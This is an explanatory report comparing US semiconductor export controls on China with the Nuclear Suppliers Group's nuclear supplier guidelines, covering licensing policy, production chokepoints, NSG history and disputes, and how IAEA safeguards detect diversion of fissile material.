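# Semiconductor export controls compared with nuclear supplier controls

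## What supplier controls are, and what chips and nuclear material have to do with them

A supplier control is an attempt to stop a capability from spreading by restricting sales of the goods needed to build it. Governments have tried this since at least the eighteenth century, when Britain banned exports of machinery for making woollen, silk, cotton and linen cloth. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021), several prominent Americans tried to get around that ban, with encouragement from Alexander Hamilton. The United States began its modern controls in 1940 with military equipment, and Congress passed a comprehensive peacetime system in 1949. That same year, the United States and its European allies formed a committee, CoCom, to coordinate what they would refuse to sell to the Soviet bloc.

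Officials and researchers often compare two supplier controls, one on nuclear trade and one on semiconductors. Since the 1970s a group of governments, now 48, has applied shared guidelines to exports of nuclear goods through the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips (chip controls) and of the machines that make chips (tool controls), and it has pressed the Netherlands and Japan to do the same. Some researchers have proposed that governments handle AI chips much as they handle uranium and plutonium.

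### Different aims

Nuclear controls seek to keep most states from acquiring nuclear weapons. Their legal foundation is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five that had tested a device before 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other parties, more than 180 states, promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

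The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna that is older than the treaty, checks whether states keep their promise not to build weapons. Its inspectors audit nuclear material and visit the sites that hold it to verify that states do not divert it to bombs. This accounting and inspection is called safeguards.

Chip controls are meant to slow one large rival in a general-purpose technology. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said the country needed "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes the measures since 2018 as intended to sustain the American lead in advanced chips and AI and to slow China's development of competing capabilities, including in defence and intelligence. Part of the concern is China's policy of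 "military-civil fusion", under which the state seeks to turn commercial advances to military use. The same processor can train a chatbot, model a protein or help to design a missile.

Success is therefore measured differently in the two cases. For nuclear weapons, one can count the states that have them. When diplomats drafted the NPT, some forecasters expected 25 to 30 nuclear-armed states within twenty years; today there are nine, including Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal. A lead in computing is a matter of degree, and it can shrink because the rival speeds up or the leader slows down. China's position also differs. It is a recognised nuclear-weapon state and a member of the NSG, so it is one of the suppliers in nuclear trade, while in chips it is the buyer that the controls target.

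Congress set out the purposes of American export controls in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (Title 50 of the U.S. Code). These include preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction, preserving the "qualitative military superiority" of the United States, and keeping its leadership in science and manufacturing.

### Bans, licences, presumptions and conditions

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the chip and tool controls. It mainly regulates dual-use goods, which have both civil and military applications, through the Export Administration Regulations. The State Department licenses munitions, the Treasury administers sanctions, and separate statutes cover nuclear materials and technology. The 2018 act gave the regulations a permanent legal basis, but the July 2025 text of their general introduction, BIS's *Part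 730*, still cited an older law that the act had repealed.

The regulations apply outside the United States when a buyer re-exports an American product or when a foreign product contains more than a set share of controlled American content. Under the foreign direct product rule, they can also cover a product made entirely abroad if its maker used certain American technology or equipment. This rule matters a great deal for chips because hardly any advanced factory runs without American tools.

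People often use "export ban" for a licence requirement, which only obliges the exporter to ask permission. Whether an export needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the use and the user, and BIS says that a relatively small percentage of the exports under its regulations require an application. Officials decide each application under a licensing policy, so the requirement does not in itself forbid the export.

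For China, that policy has varied from one good to another, as the Congressional Research Service (2021) explained before the chip rules. Arms sales had been banned outright since 1989. Congress had mandated a policy of denial for satellites and space equipment. Goods on the national-security list that would make a direct and significant contribution to China's military fell under a presumption of denial, which means that officials refuse a licence unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. Police and crime-control equipment also needed a licence, but without a presumption of denial.

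In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved exports of one class of AI chips to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The class includes the Nvidia H200, and BIS defined it partly by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. BIS expected the change to bring about 100 more licence applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default. A presumption of denial therefore works partly by discouraging applications, so the number of refused licences understates its effect.

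The same rule contains conditions of supply, which a buyer must accept before a supplier will export. The Chinese recipient has to screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. Other terms bind the seller. For instance, an independent American laboratory has to test samples of each shipment, and the seller may ship to China and Macau no more than half as many units of the product as it ships to customers in the United States. In nuclear trade, the usual condition is that the buyer accept IAEA safeguards.

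These instruments have little effect if buyers can easily get the good elsewhere. A chokepoint is a necessary good made by so few suppliers that they can deny it to a buyer. Both production chains described below have chokepoints, but not at every step.

### How an AI chip is made

Engineers design chips by laying out billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, with specialised software. The American companies Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom are among the leading sellers of the resulting chips. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the controls by Barath Harithas and Andreas Schumacher, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, names three leaders in the design software: Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, which is German and American.

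Nvidia and most of its competitors own no chip factories, so they send their designs to a contract manufacturer, or foundry, for fabrication. Machines at the foundry deposit a thin film on a disc of silicon and coat the film with a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto the coating, and other machines etch the pattern into the film. The cycle repeats for dozens of layers over several months.

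Lithography is the tightest bottleneck in the supply of chipmaking tools. ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that sells machines for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the most advanced way to print chips. The older method, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV), prints coarser lines, but a factory can print features of similar size by splitting one pattern into several exposures. Harithas and Schumacher compare this to making a detailed picture from several simpler stencils. Every extra exposure takes time and adds another chance of error. The other tools come mostly from American companies (Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA) and from Tokyo Electron of Japan.

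The most important foundry is the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most of the world's leading-edge chips. *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout? (2026)* ranks Taiwan first in both fabrication and packaging, and Japan first in materials such as the light-sensitive coating. The analysis is unsigned, so it is a weak source for exact shares.

A fast processor is of little use if data reaches it slowly, so AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of memory chips stacked on top of one another and joined by thousands of vertical connections. According to CSIS, HBM moves 3.35 terabytes a second, more than 130 times the 25 gigabytes a second of conventional memory. In 2023 the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung supplied 53 and 38 percent of the market, and the American company Micron supplied the other 9 percent.

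*Packaging*, the last stage, mounts the processor and its memory stacks close together in one unit. It used to be routine, but it now affects performance, and a manufacturer can use it to combine several older chips into something closer to a modern one. For these reasons, the United States came to restrict some packaging tools as well.

No country covers this whole chain. The United States leads in design and in several kinds of tool, but it cannot fully cut off a buyer unless companies in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also restrict their sales. Washington can get those governments to agree, or it can reach the companies through the foreign direct product rule.

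### How a state obtains bomb material

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Both ways of making it begin with uranium ore.

Many countries have uranium ore. Kazakhstan mines the most, followed by Canada, and Namibia and Australia are also large producers. A mill turns the ore into a concentrated powder called yellowcake. Natural uranium cannot be used directly in a bomb because only about 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a nuclear chain reaction. Almost all the rest is the heavier uranium-238.

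On the uranium route, the state enriches the uranium, raising its share of uranium-235. A plant converts the yellowcake to a gas and feeds it through centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders in which the heavier isotope drifts towards the wall. Each centrifuge separates only a little, so an enrichment plant links hundreds or thousands of them. Most power reactors run on fuel of 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, while weapons designers prefer about 90 percent. The same type of centrifuge can produce both. Russia has the largest enrichment capacity, and most of the rest belongs to China, France and Urenco, a British-Dutch-German company.

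A state that takes the plutonium route needs a reactor, where some of the uranium-238 in the fuel turns into plutonium. The state then has to reprocess the spent fuel by dissolving it in acid and separating the plutonium chemically. This requires heavy shielding because the fuel is intensely radioactive. France and Russia run the large commercial reprocessing plants.

The last step is to build the weapon, which means shaping the metal and surrounding it with explosives or other parts that bring it together fast enough. This is difficult, but the basic designs date from 1945, and governments have long treated fissile material as the main obstacle. Supplier controls therefore concentrate on the material and on the equipment for enrichment and reprocessing.

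### Three tests

*Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey 2023), a paper for Congress, distinguishes three purposes for which the United States has tried to use export controls. The government may want to deny a buyer a good, to stop its own companies from selling it, or to signal disapproval. A control can serve either of the last two purposes even if the buyer gets the good elsewhere. The three tests below are about denial, the purpose that chip and nuclear controls share. Congress recognised something close to each test in the 2018 act.

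**Multilateralism** concerns how many suppliers share the rules. According to the policy statement in the U.S. Code, multilateral controls are the most effective, and unilateral ones work less well on goods that are widely available from foreign sources. An assessment should first identify who makes a good, then check who belongs to the group. Three governments may be enough if only three countries make a machine, while forty-eight may be too few if a capable producer is outside the group. Casey reserves "multilateral" for regimes open in principle to any state that meets the conditions, such as the NSG, and calls closed circles of like-minded states "plurilateral". The test here covers both. Because export-control groups have rested on informal understandings without binding international commitments, national laws and licensing decisions are better evidence than membership or communiqués.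 The Congressional Research Service found that differences in controls and licensing persisted between the United States and the governments it had coordinated with on chips.

**Enforceability** concerns whether governments or inspectors find breaches and punish them. According to Congress, enforcement requires monitoring, intelligence, investigation, adequate penalties, and the ability to stop a shipment quickly. Seizures, prosecutions, fines and inspection findings all count as evidence, as does the delay between a breach and its punishment. Cadence, the design-software company, for example, pleaded guilty in July 2025 over sales to a Chinese military university made between 2015 and 2021. A rise in prosecutions can mean better detection or more smuggling, and telling which requires some estimate of the total illicit trade. It also matters whether officials can inspect the buyer. IAEA inspectors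 have agreements that give them access to declared sites, while BIS has had trouble inspecting licensed users in China.

**Chokepoint durability** is how long buyers lack a substitute. They can find another supplier, which American regulators call "foreign availability", or learn to make the product themselves. Useful evidence includes the dates of the first working substitute and the first adequate supply of it, which can be years apart, along with its quality and cost. The US Defense Department concluded in 2007 that strict American controls on satellites had encouraged other countries, including allies, to build their own space industries, though some analysts reject that finding. A study of India's space programme, which Casey cites, estimated that a determined target needs fifteen to twenty years of heavy investment to develop a substitute.

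Two things can distort the dates. Buyers who expect a control can stockpile, which delays its effect. A buyer may also have been working on a substitute already. In 2014, eight years before the October 2022 rules, China adopted a plan to lead the world in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030, so a new Chinese chip or tool is not by itself proof that the controls led to it.

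## The Nuclear Suppliers Group, 1974 to 2026

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a Canadian-supplied reactor that used heavy water from the United States. (Heavy water slows neutrons, which lets a reactor run on natural uranium.) Indian engineers had separated the plutonium by reprocessing. India had never joined the NPT, so the test did not violate the treaty. Louis Reitmann (2025), in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, a brief for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, takes the test as evidence that the export controls of the time were too weak to prevent proliferation.

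Seven governments began meeting in London in 1975 to agree on common rules for nuclear exports: Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, Britain, the United States and West Germany. The Soviet Union was the target of CoCom's controls, but here it was one of the suppliers. Both blocs exported nuclear technology, and neither stood to gain from more nuclear-armed states. By January 1978 the "London Club" had grown to fifteen governments, including East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia. They had agreed on guidelines in 1977, according to VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*, and the IAEA published them the next year as Information Circular 254 (INFCIRC/254). The group has continued to revise them.

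### The Zangger Committee and the 1992 reforms

The London governments could build on earlier work. Under Article III.2 of the NPT, a party may not provide a non-nuclear-weapon state with nuclear material, or with equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process or produce it, unless safeguards will cover the material. The treaty does not define "especially designed or prepared", so fifteen governments met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974 under Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor, to decide which goods the phrase covers. The Zangger Committee's own account, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), dates their agreement to 1972, and the IAEA published it in September 1974. The agreement contained the first "trigger list", so called because exporting a listed item triggers a demand for safeguards.

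The Zangger Committee still exists, with 39 members, all of which also belong to the NSG. Because it interprets one paragraph of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, only parties to the treaty can join, and its list covers only the material and equipment within that paragraph's scope. The list excludes dual-use goods and technology such as reactor designs. The committee's conditions of supply apply to sales to non-nuclear-weapon states outside the treaty. These buyers must not divert the material to explosives, must accept safeguards on what they receive and on any material they produce with it, and must impose the same terms on any re-export.

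The NSG did not have these limits. It could include France, a major supplier that did not join the NPT until 1992, and it could add goods and conditions that the treaty does not mention. Members have kept the two bodies separate but made their trigger lists similar. Neither body's decisions are binding under international law.

The group was inactive from 1978 to 1991, though its guidelines stayed in place. It revived partly because of the discovery that Iraq, a party to the NPT, had run a secret weapons programme. Iraq had bought dual-use goods that were not on the trigger list and used them to make listed items. The group's own history, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), also credits a committee of the 1990 NPT review conference, which had recommended that suppliers sell only to states that accept safeguards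 on all their nuclear activities.

At a 1992 meeting in Warsaw, the participants adopted that condition. They also drew up a second list, for dual-use goods, and agreed to share information about suspicious procurement and to notify one another when they refused a sale.

### The two lists

The current edition of INFCIRC/254 dates from 21 April 2026. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) told diplomats in New York the following month that this edition incorporates the decisions of three annual meetings, from 2023 to 2025. The changes the group has reported from those years are to its control lists. In 2025, for example, it lowered the temperature range at which suppliers control turboexpanders, machines that cool a gas by expanding it through a turbine. The paragraphs on conditions of supply are in the same order as in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023).

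The trigger list in Part 1 of the guidelines covers nuclear material, reactors, and plants for enrichment, reprocessing, conversion, fuel fabrication and heavy water. It also covers equipment made specially for them, such as gas centrifuges, and the related technology. The list is illustrative, so governments must judge whether an unlisted component was specially made for nuclear use.

Part 2 contains the dual-use list, which includes certain valves, pumps and lasers. The entries are exact and narrow because these goods also have ordinary industrial buyers. Radiation-shielding windows, for instance, are listed because a weapons laboratory could use them, but only those above set technical limits are covered. Since 2004 a "catch-all" provision has also given governments a basis for stopping unlisted goods that they suspect a weapons programme will use.

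The group's technical experts also propose removing items from control. According to Reitmann, one reason is that some goods become so widely available that suppliers no longer have a chokepoint.

### What a buyer has to accept

When a state without nuclear weapons wants to buy a power reactor, its government first formally assures the supplier's government that it will not use the reactor, or anything derived from it, for a nuclear explosive. It also agrees with the supplier on how to guard the plant, in line with IAEA recommendations.

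In 1992 the group added the full-scope safeguards requirement, which requires the buyer to have in force an agreement with the IAEA that puts all nuclear material in its current and future peaceful activities under safeguards. Until then, the group's rules let a supplier accept safeguards on only the exported reactor and its fuel, while the buyer ran other plants that no inspector visited. States that join the NPT without nuclear weapons must conclude such an agreement anyway, so the condition mainly shut out India, Pakistan and Israel.

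The buyer also promises not to resell the goods unless the next recipient gives the same assurances. To resell heavy water, weapons-usable material, or enrichment or reprocessing equipment, the buyer needs the original supplier's consent too. Even if the buyer meets every condition, the supplier should approve the sale only if it is satisfied that the sale would not contribute to proliferation. The group added this "Non-Proliferation Principle" in 1994 to cover states that belong to the treaty but may be violating it.

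Enrichment and reprocessing equipment is subject to stricter terms. The buyer must be an NPT party in full compliance, with no serious safeguards breach outstanding, and must follow the NSG guidelines in its own exports. Normally it must also have an Additional Protocol in force, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access. The supplier of an enrichment plant should seek a binding promise that the buyer will not enrich above 20 percent, well short of weapons grade. Suppliers try most directly to make their chokepoint last through a further term, under which they should withhold design and manufacturing knowledge as far as practicable, so that the buyer can run the machines but not copy them.

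The full-scope requirement has two exceptions. A supplier may sell to a state without full-scope safeguards if the goods are essential for the safe operation of an existing reactor that is under safeguards. The requirement also does not apply to agreements made on or before 3 April 1992 or, for governments that adopted the guidelines later, to agreements made before they adopted them. Sales under this "grandfather" clause should still go only to facilities under IAEA safeguards.

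For dual-use goods, the licensing officer weighs the risk instead of applying such fixed conditions. The officer considers whether the goods suit the stated use, whether the buyer has been involved in secret procurement, and whether the buyer's country has its own export controls.

### Refusals, meetings and enforcement

When a participant refuses to license a dual-use item, it notifies the others. If the same buyer then applies to another participant for the same item, that government must consult the one that refused before approving the sale. This is meant to stop a buyer from trying one supplier after another until one agrees. The second government may still approve the sale, because the group never votes on licences. Refusals can also affect trigger-list sales, since suppliers should be especially cautious about selling sensitive equipment to a state where several participants have refused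 particular buyers.

The IAEA has long wanted to see these notices, which could help it spot a hidden programme. Some participants worry about the security of the commercial information in them, and the group has not reached consensus on sharing them.

The group has no secretariat and no general budget. Japan's mission in Vienna handles the paperwork, and the chair usually passes to another government each year. A Consultative Group meets at least twice a year to discuss the guidelines, technical experts review the lists, and customs and licensing officials compare cases. All 48 governments meet once a year in a plenary, which decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a change to the guidelines. Each government can apply a list change as soon as the plenary agrees to it or wait for the IAEA's edition, which appears every three years, so participants may use different lists for some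 time.

Enforcement depends entirely on national law. Participants should have licensing rules and penalties, but nobody checks whether they do. In the United States, the Energy Department regulates transfers of nuclear technology, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulates exports of nuclear equipment and material, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. BIS handles dual-use goods. An exporter who breaks the rules violates the law of a particular country, such as the United States, Britain or China, and can be prosecuted there.

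If a buyer breaks its promises, the suppliers should consult one another and consider suspending sales during the consultations. If the IAEA's governing board finds a state in breach of its safeguards obligations, the group should hold an extraordinary plenary within a month. Each government or the UN Security Council still decides whether to cut the buyer off.

This gives the group mixed results on the tests, even before considering specific cases. It relies on outside systems, IAEA inspections and national courts, for enforcement. Its membership looks strong, since the 48 members include all five recognised nuclear-weapon states and all the large exporters of reactors and enrichment services. Three cases are a better guide to how effective that membership is.

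### The 2008 waiver for India

In July 2005 the United States and India announced that they would cooperate on civil nuclear energy. The full-scope requirement blocked this, because India kept its weapons programme outside safeguards. The United States therefore asked the other participants for an exemption. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland expressed reservations about how few conditions the draft contained, but the group agreed to an exemption in September 2008 after three days of intense American diplomacy.

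India agreed to separate its civilian and military nuclear facilities, put the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards, and conclude an Additional Protocol. It also promised to follow the NSG guidelines and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. In return, suppliers may sell it trigger-list and dual-use goods for its safeguarded civilian facilities. Participants report the trigger-list sales they approve and consult on the policy at every plenary.

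Critics of the waiver doubt that India's civilian and military nuclear programmes are really separate, and Reitmann notes the complaint that nuclear material still passes between them. Critics also object that imported fuel for India's power reactors leaves more domestic uranium for its weapons. Supporters say that inspectors now cover facilities they could not enter before, and that India has accepted export rules it used to reject as an imposition.

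The waiver for India is mixed evidence of the strength of multilateralism. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the United States sought the consent of every other participant before its own companies sold reactors or fuel to India, which suggests that the rules mattered. However, several smaller suppliers had serious doubts and still gave way to the United States. India, whose test had led to the founding of the group, became the only country exempt from the group's main condition.

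### China's reactors in Pakistan

China joined the group in May 2004. That year it invoked the grandfather clause to supply reactors to Pakistan, which, like India, has nuclear facilities outside safeguards. Other participants objected that the document China cited was not a supply agreement.

Other governments had already had this argument with Russia, which sold fuel and equipment to India between the late 1990s and 2007 and claimed the exceptions for safety and for earlier agreements. They replied that the agreement Russia cited was only a framework for cooperation, with no concrete commitment to supply anything. They also found too little evidence that any reactor's safety was at risk.

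In both cases, the objectors could only protest. The group takes no collective decisions on exports and has no procedure for ruling on what an exception means, so the exporting government in effect decides for itself whether an exception applies. Chinese companies have continued to build reactors in Pakistan, at Chashma and Karachi, and the trade remains a source of friction among the suppliers.

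China's sales reflect worse on the group than the Indian waiver does, even though the waiver changed more. The United States asked for an exception and accepted some conditions in return, whereas China read an existing exception broadly and gave the other participants nothing. Membership therefore does not guarantee that a capable producer will apply the rules as the others understand them. It did at least oblige China to take part in the consultations and defend its reading.

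### The dispute over India's membership

India declared its adherence to the guidelines in May 2016, and Pakistan did so nine days later. Both sought full membership, and neither has it. The factors that participants consider when a government applies include whether it can supply the listed goods, whether it has working export controls, and whether it belongs to the NPT or an equivalent treaty and complies with it. India and Pakistan cannot meet the treaty criterion without giving up their weapons. However, these are only "factors" to consider, so a government outside the treaty is not automatically excluded. France took part for years before it joined the NPT, although it was a recognised nuclear-weapon state.

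Supporters argue that India's membership would strengthen the non-proliferation system. Opponents reply that India already follows the guidelines, that consensus would be harder with more members, and that admitting a nuclear-armed state outside the treaty would go against the group's principles. China has tied India's case to Pakistan's. Pakistan's proliferation record, above all the network through which A. Q. Khan sold enrichment technology to other states, further weakens its case. In 2024 several significant suppliers in Europe, North America and the Asia-Pacific region also reportedly did not want to admit either country yet, even though some had endorsed India in principle, so China does not appear to be the only obstacle.

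India and Pakistan remain "adherents", along with Israel, Namibia, Jordan and the United Arab Emirates. These governments have told the IAEA that they will follow the guidelines. Nobody verifies this, and adherence brings no rights in the group. Many other governments follow the rules without a declaration, often because UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) obliges every state to have effective controls on goods for weapons of mass destruction. They include some of the world's largest shipping hubs, which Reitmann regards as models of how to apply export controls. Well over 48 governments therefore use the rules.

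India's exports are probably under much the same rules whether or not it joins the group. While the stalemate over its membership lasts, India doesn't regularly take part when members share information about suspicious buyers. The members also avoid giving it a veto, which it could use against later changes to the guidelines or against Pakistan's admission.

### Since Russia's invasion of Ukraine

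Russia and Ukraine both belong to the group, so after the invasion of February 2022 any change to the rules still needed the consent of both. The formal work has continued. The 2022 plenary met in Warsaw, and *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (2026), delivered for the group's Argentine chair, lists later plenaries in Buenos Aires, Rio de Janeiro and Cape Town. The participants agreed on changes to the lists in 2023, 2024 and 2025. In 2024 they also endorsed a five-year review of enrichment technology, which found no need to change the relevant rules.

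The confidential work has fared worse. Reitmann reports that participants share less information as tensions rise, because they are reluctant to confide in governments they regard as geopolitical competitors. This is hard to observe from outside, and he gives no figures for it. If he is right, the problem is serious, because the system of refusal notices works only if governments tell each other whom they have refused and why. Otherwise, a buyer refused in one country could succeed in another whose officials never learned of the suspicion.

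The group's public description of itself has also changed slightly. In the 2022 version, the group stated that it issued a public statement at the end of each plenary. The version that the IAEA published in May 2026 omits that sentence and still relies on the 2019 plenary for the group's position on North Korea. This may be only editing, but it would also fit a group that can still agree on machinery specifications and struggles to agree on statements about countries.

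In the same month, the NPT review conference in New York failed to agree on a final document, as the two before it had. Parties to the treaty normally hold these conferences every five years to assess how it is working, and they adopt final documents by consensus. The failure does not change the NSG's guidelines, because the group rests on its participants' decisions and national laws, and no review conference can amend or repeal its rules. The group also continued to develop after earlier failures. The 1990 conference adopted no final document, but one of its committees produced the recommendation that became the full-scope requirement two years later.

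The failure deprives the suppliers of some support from the treaty's other members. In 1995 the parties endorsed full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply, and in 2010 they encouraged all states to use multilaterally agreed guidelines in their own export controls. These endorsements help the suppliers argue that their rules are more than exporters' own preferences. The 2015 and 2022 conferences produced only papers by committee chairs on the subject, so the 2010 text is still the latest that all parties have accepted. Over time, repeated failures could also lead states to leave the treaty. Suppliers can easily demand full-scope safeguards while nearly every state is a member and routinely accepts inspection. If states left, suppliers would have to choose between losing customers and relaxing the condition.

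### The charge that it is a cartel

Developing countries have long complained that the guidelines hamper their access to nuclear energy, and some critics describe the group as a cartel. The critics object that states that have complied with the NPT must meet further conditions that supplier governments write in closed meetings. The NPT review conferences have given them some support. In 2000 the parties asked suppliers to be transparent and to ensure that their guidelines did not hamper the development of nuclear energy.

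The suppliers answer the charge that they are a cartel by saying that they compete for customers and neither limit supply nor decide on licences together. This is a fair reply if "cartel" has its usual meaning of an agreement on prices or quantities. But they do have a commercial interest in common rules. The group speaks of a "level playing field", meaning that no exporter can win a contract by asking for weaker safeguards than its rivals.

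The suppliers state that they have refused few parties to the NPT and that almost all their refusals concerned countries with unsafeguarded nuclear programmes. Reitmann adds that neither a 2022 report by the UN Secretary-General nor that year's review of Resolution 1540 contained evidence that export controls unnecessarily hinder peaceful trade. In 2022, authorities across the European Union refused 0.04 percent of exports under export controls of all kinds. These figures make it hard to argue that the controls block much ordinary trade. But, as with chip licences, they don't include buyers who never applied because they expected a refusal. Moreover, the stricter terms for enrichment and reprocessing plants are meant to discourage sales.

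The group defends its secrecy by arguing that confidential meetings allow frank discussion and make consensus easier, and that it publishes its decisions. Some participants still resist greater openness. Any supplier may apply to join, but every existing participant must agree to admit it.

The charge of discrimination is the hardest to answer. The suppliers point out that the rules also apply within the group, and that most participants are importers who must give the same assurances as anyone else. This addresses the difference between members and non-members, but not the difference between states with nuclear weapons and states without them, since the full-scope requirement applies only to the latter. The NPT itself draws that line, and its parties accepted it when they joined. India never joined and has tested weapons, but since 2008 it has been able to import reactors and fuel while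 keeping part of its programme closed to inspectors, which a state that gave up the option of nuclear weapons cannot do.

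## How safeguards on fissile material detect diversion

A promise to use a reactor or its fuel peacefully means little unless someone checks after delivery. The IAEA does this in nuclear trade, but exported AI chips usually get no comparable check. The agency's inspection powers vary by state. They are widest under the full-scope agreements that suppliers demand, which the IAEA calls comprehensive. In India, Pakistan and Israel, the agency may inspect only particular facilities and materials. Each of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states offers a list of facilities, and the agency chooses which of them to inspect.

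According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary*, inspectors working under a comprehensive safeguards agreement look for missing declared material, undeclared production at declared plants, and undeclared plants or material. The oldest methods detect missing material.

### Declarations and accounts

A state first declares its nuclear material and the design of every plant that handles it. Full accounting starts once uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel, so it leaves out mines and mills. The state must still report most imports and exports of yellowcake. Inspectors compare each new plant with its declared design, and they may return until they confirm that the operator has decommissioned it.

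The operator divides the plant into areas and records what enters and leaves each one. Periodically, usually once a year, the operator also measures everything on hand. The state sends the figures to the IAEA, and inspectors check them against the plant's records and make measurements of their own. The gap between the books and the count is the "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = (opening inventory + additions − removals) − closing inventory

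At a power reactor, where the fuel comes in countable assemblies, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and any other figure needs an explanation. At plants that process powders, liquids or gases, MUF is almost never zero because every measurement contains some error. It can even be negative, as if the plant had gained material. Inspectors have to judge whether the figure is larger than measurement error would explain.

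### How much and how soon

The IAEA plans its checks around the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of material that could be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacturing. For plutonium this is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent uranium-235) it is 25 kg of uranium-235. For less enriched uranium it is 75 kg of uranium-235, about the amount in 10 tonnes of natural uranium.

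Inspectors also need to detect missing material early enough for other governments to react. The agency therefore estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into finished metal parts for a weapon.

| Starting material | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days |
| Pure compounds of either, or unused fuel that contains plutonium | 1 to 3 weeks |
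| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel | 1 to 3 months |
| Natural uranium, or uranium enriched below 20 percent | 3 to 12 months |

These estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. They determine how often inspectors should visit. An annual count might be enough for ordinary reactor fuel, but it might not reveal the theft of plutonium metal until many months after the metal had been made into a bomb.

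In 1977, an advisory group proposed the first numerical goals for detecting diversion. *Adequacy of IAEA's safeguards for achieving timely detection* recounts that the group offered them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) accepted them, as provisional guidelines for planning inspections. Because they are only guidelines, the agency can miss them without breaking any rule.

### What the accounts can miss

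The IAEA expects an error of about 0.2 percent when an enrichment plant balances its material accounts, and about 1 percent at a reprocessing plant. For a reprocessing plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and balances its accounts annually, a 1 percent error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities of 8 kg each.

That 80 kg is one standard deviation, the typical size of the error. Analysts usually treat MUF as suspicious only when it exceeds two or three standard deviations, here 160 or 240 kg. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a plant from which nothing had been taken would exceed 160 kg about 2.3 percent of the time. A plant from which someone had taken 8 kg would exceed it about 2.9 percent of the time, so the test barely distinguishes the two cases. A lower threshold would detect more thefts, but it would also put more innocent states under suspicion.

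More frequent accounting makes a sudden loss easier to detect. With monthly accounts and the same 1 percent error, each balance would cover about 667 kg and have an uncertainty of about 7 kg. A sudden loss of 8 kg would then be slightly larger than the typical error. But someone who took 700 grams a month could still hide the theft, and some errors, such as those from a badly calibrated scale, recur every month and do not average out.

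### Seals, cameras and inspectors

Because accounting has these limits, the agency also watches the material between visits. After measuring the contents of a store, an inspector can seal the door. The simplest seals are loops of wire with unique markings, while electronic ones monitor a fibre-optic cable and log every opening. Cameras and radiation detectors record movements, and some send their data to Vienna. The agency aims to maintain "continuity of knowledge", which means that inspectors can rely on the earlier measurement if the seal is intact and the recordings show nothing unusual. A broken seal does not prove theft, but inspectors then have to measure again.

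A state could secretly produce plutonium by irradiating undeclared uranium in a safeguarded research reactor and then removing it. Inspectors can detect this with instruments that measure the temperature and flow of the coolant, which show how much power the reactor has actually produced.

Inspectors make routine visits, sometimes without notice, and test a random sample of the items in a store. They calculate the sample size as follows:

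n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

The number of items inspectors must test depends on how many items are in the store, the accepted chance of missing a theft, and the smallest number of items from which a thief would have to steal to obtain a significant quantity. Take a store of 200 cans, each holding 2 kg of plutonium. A thief would have to empty four cans to get a significant quantity, which is 8 kg. Inspectors must test 88 cans for a 90 percent chance of picking at least one empty can, or 32 for a 50 percent chance. A thief might instead take 200 grams from each of 40 cans. Testing 12 cans would then give a 90 percent chance of picking an affected one, but the instruments would have to detect a 10 percent shortfall.

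To hide diversion, operators can falsify records, substitute dummy fuel assemblies, or borrow material from another plant during an inspection. Environmental sampling is harder to evade. Inspectors wipe surfaces with clean cotton cloth, and laboratories analyse single particles of the collected dust, which can reveal that a plant handled undeclared material.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

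Most of these methods work only at places the IAEA knows about. In Iraq, the case that helped revive the NSG, inspectors had regularly checked the declared material under a comprehensive agreement without raising an alarm. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers from the UN Security Council found that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium in undeclared buildings, some of which were on the same site the IAEA had been inspecting.

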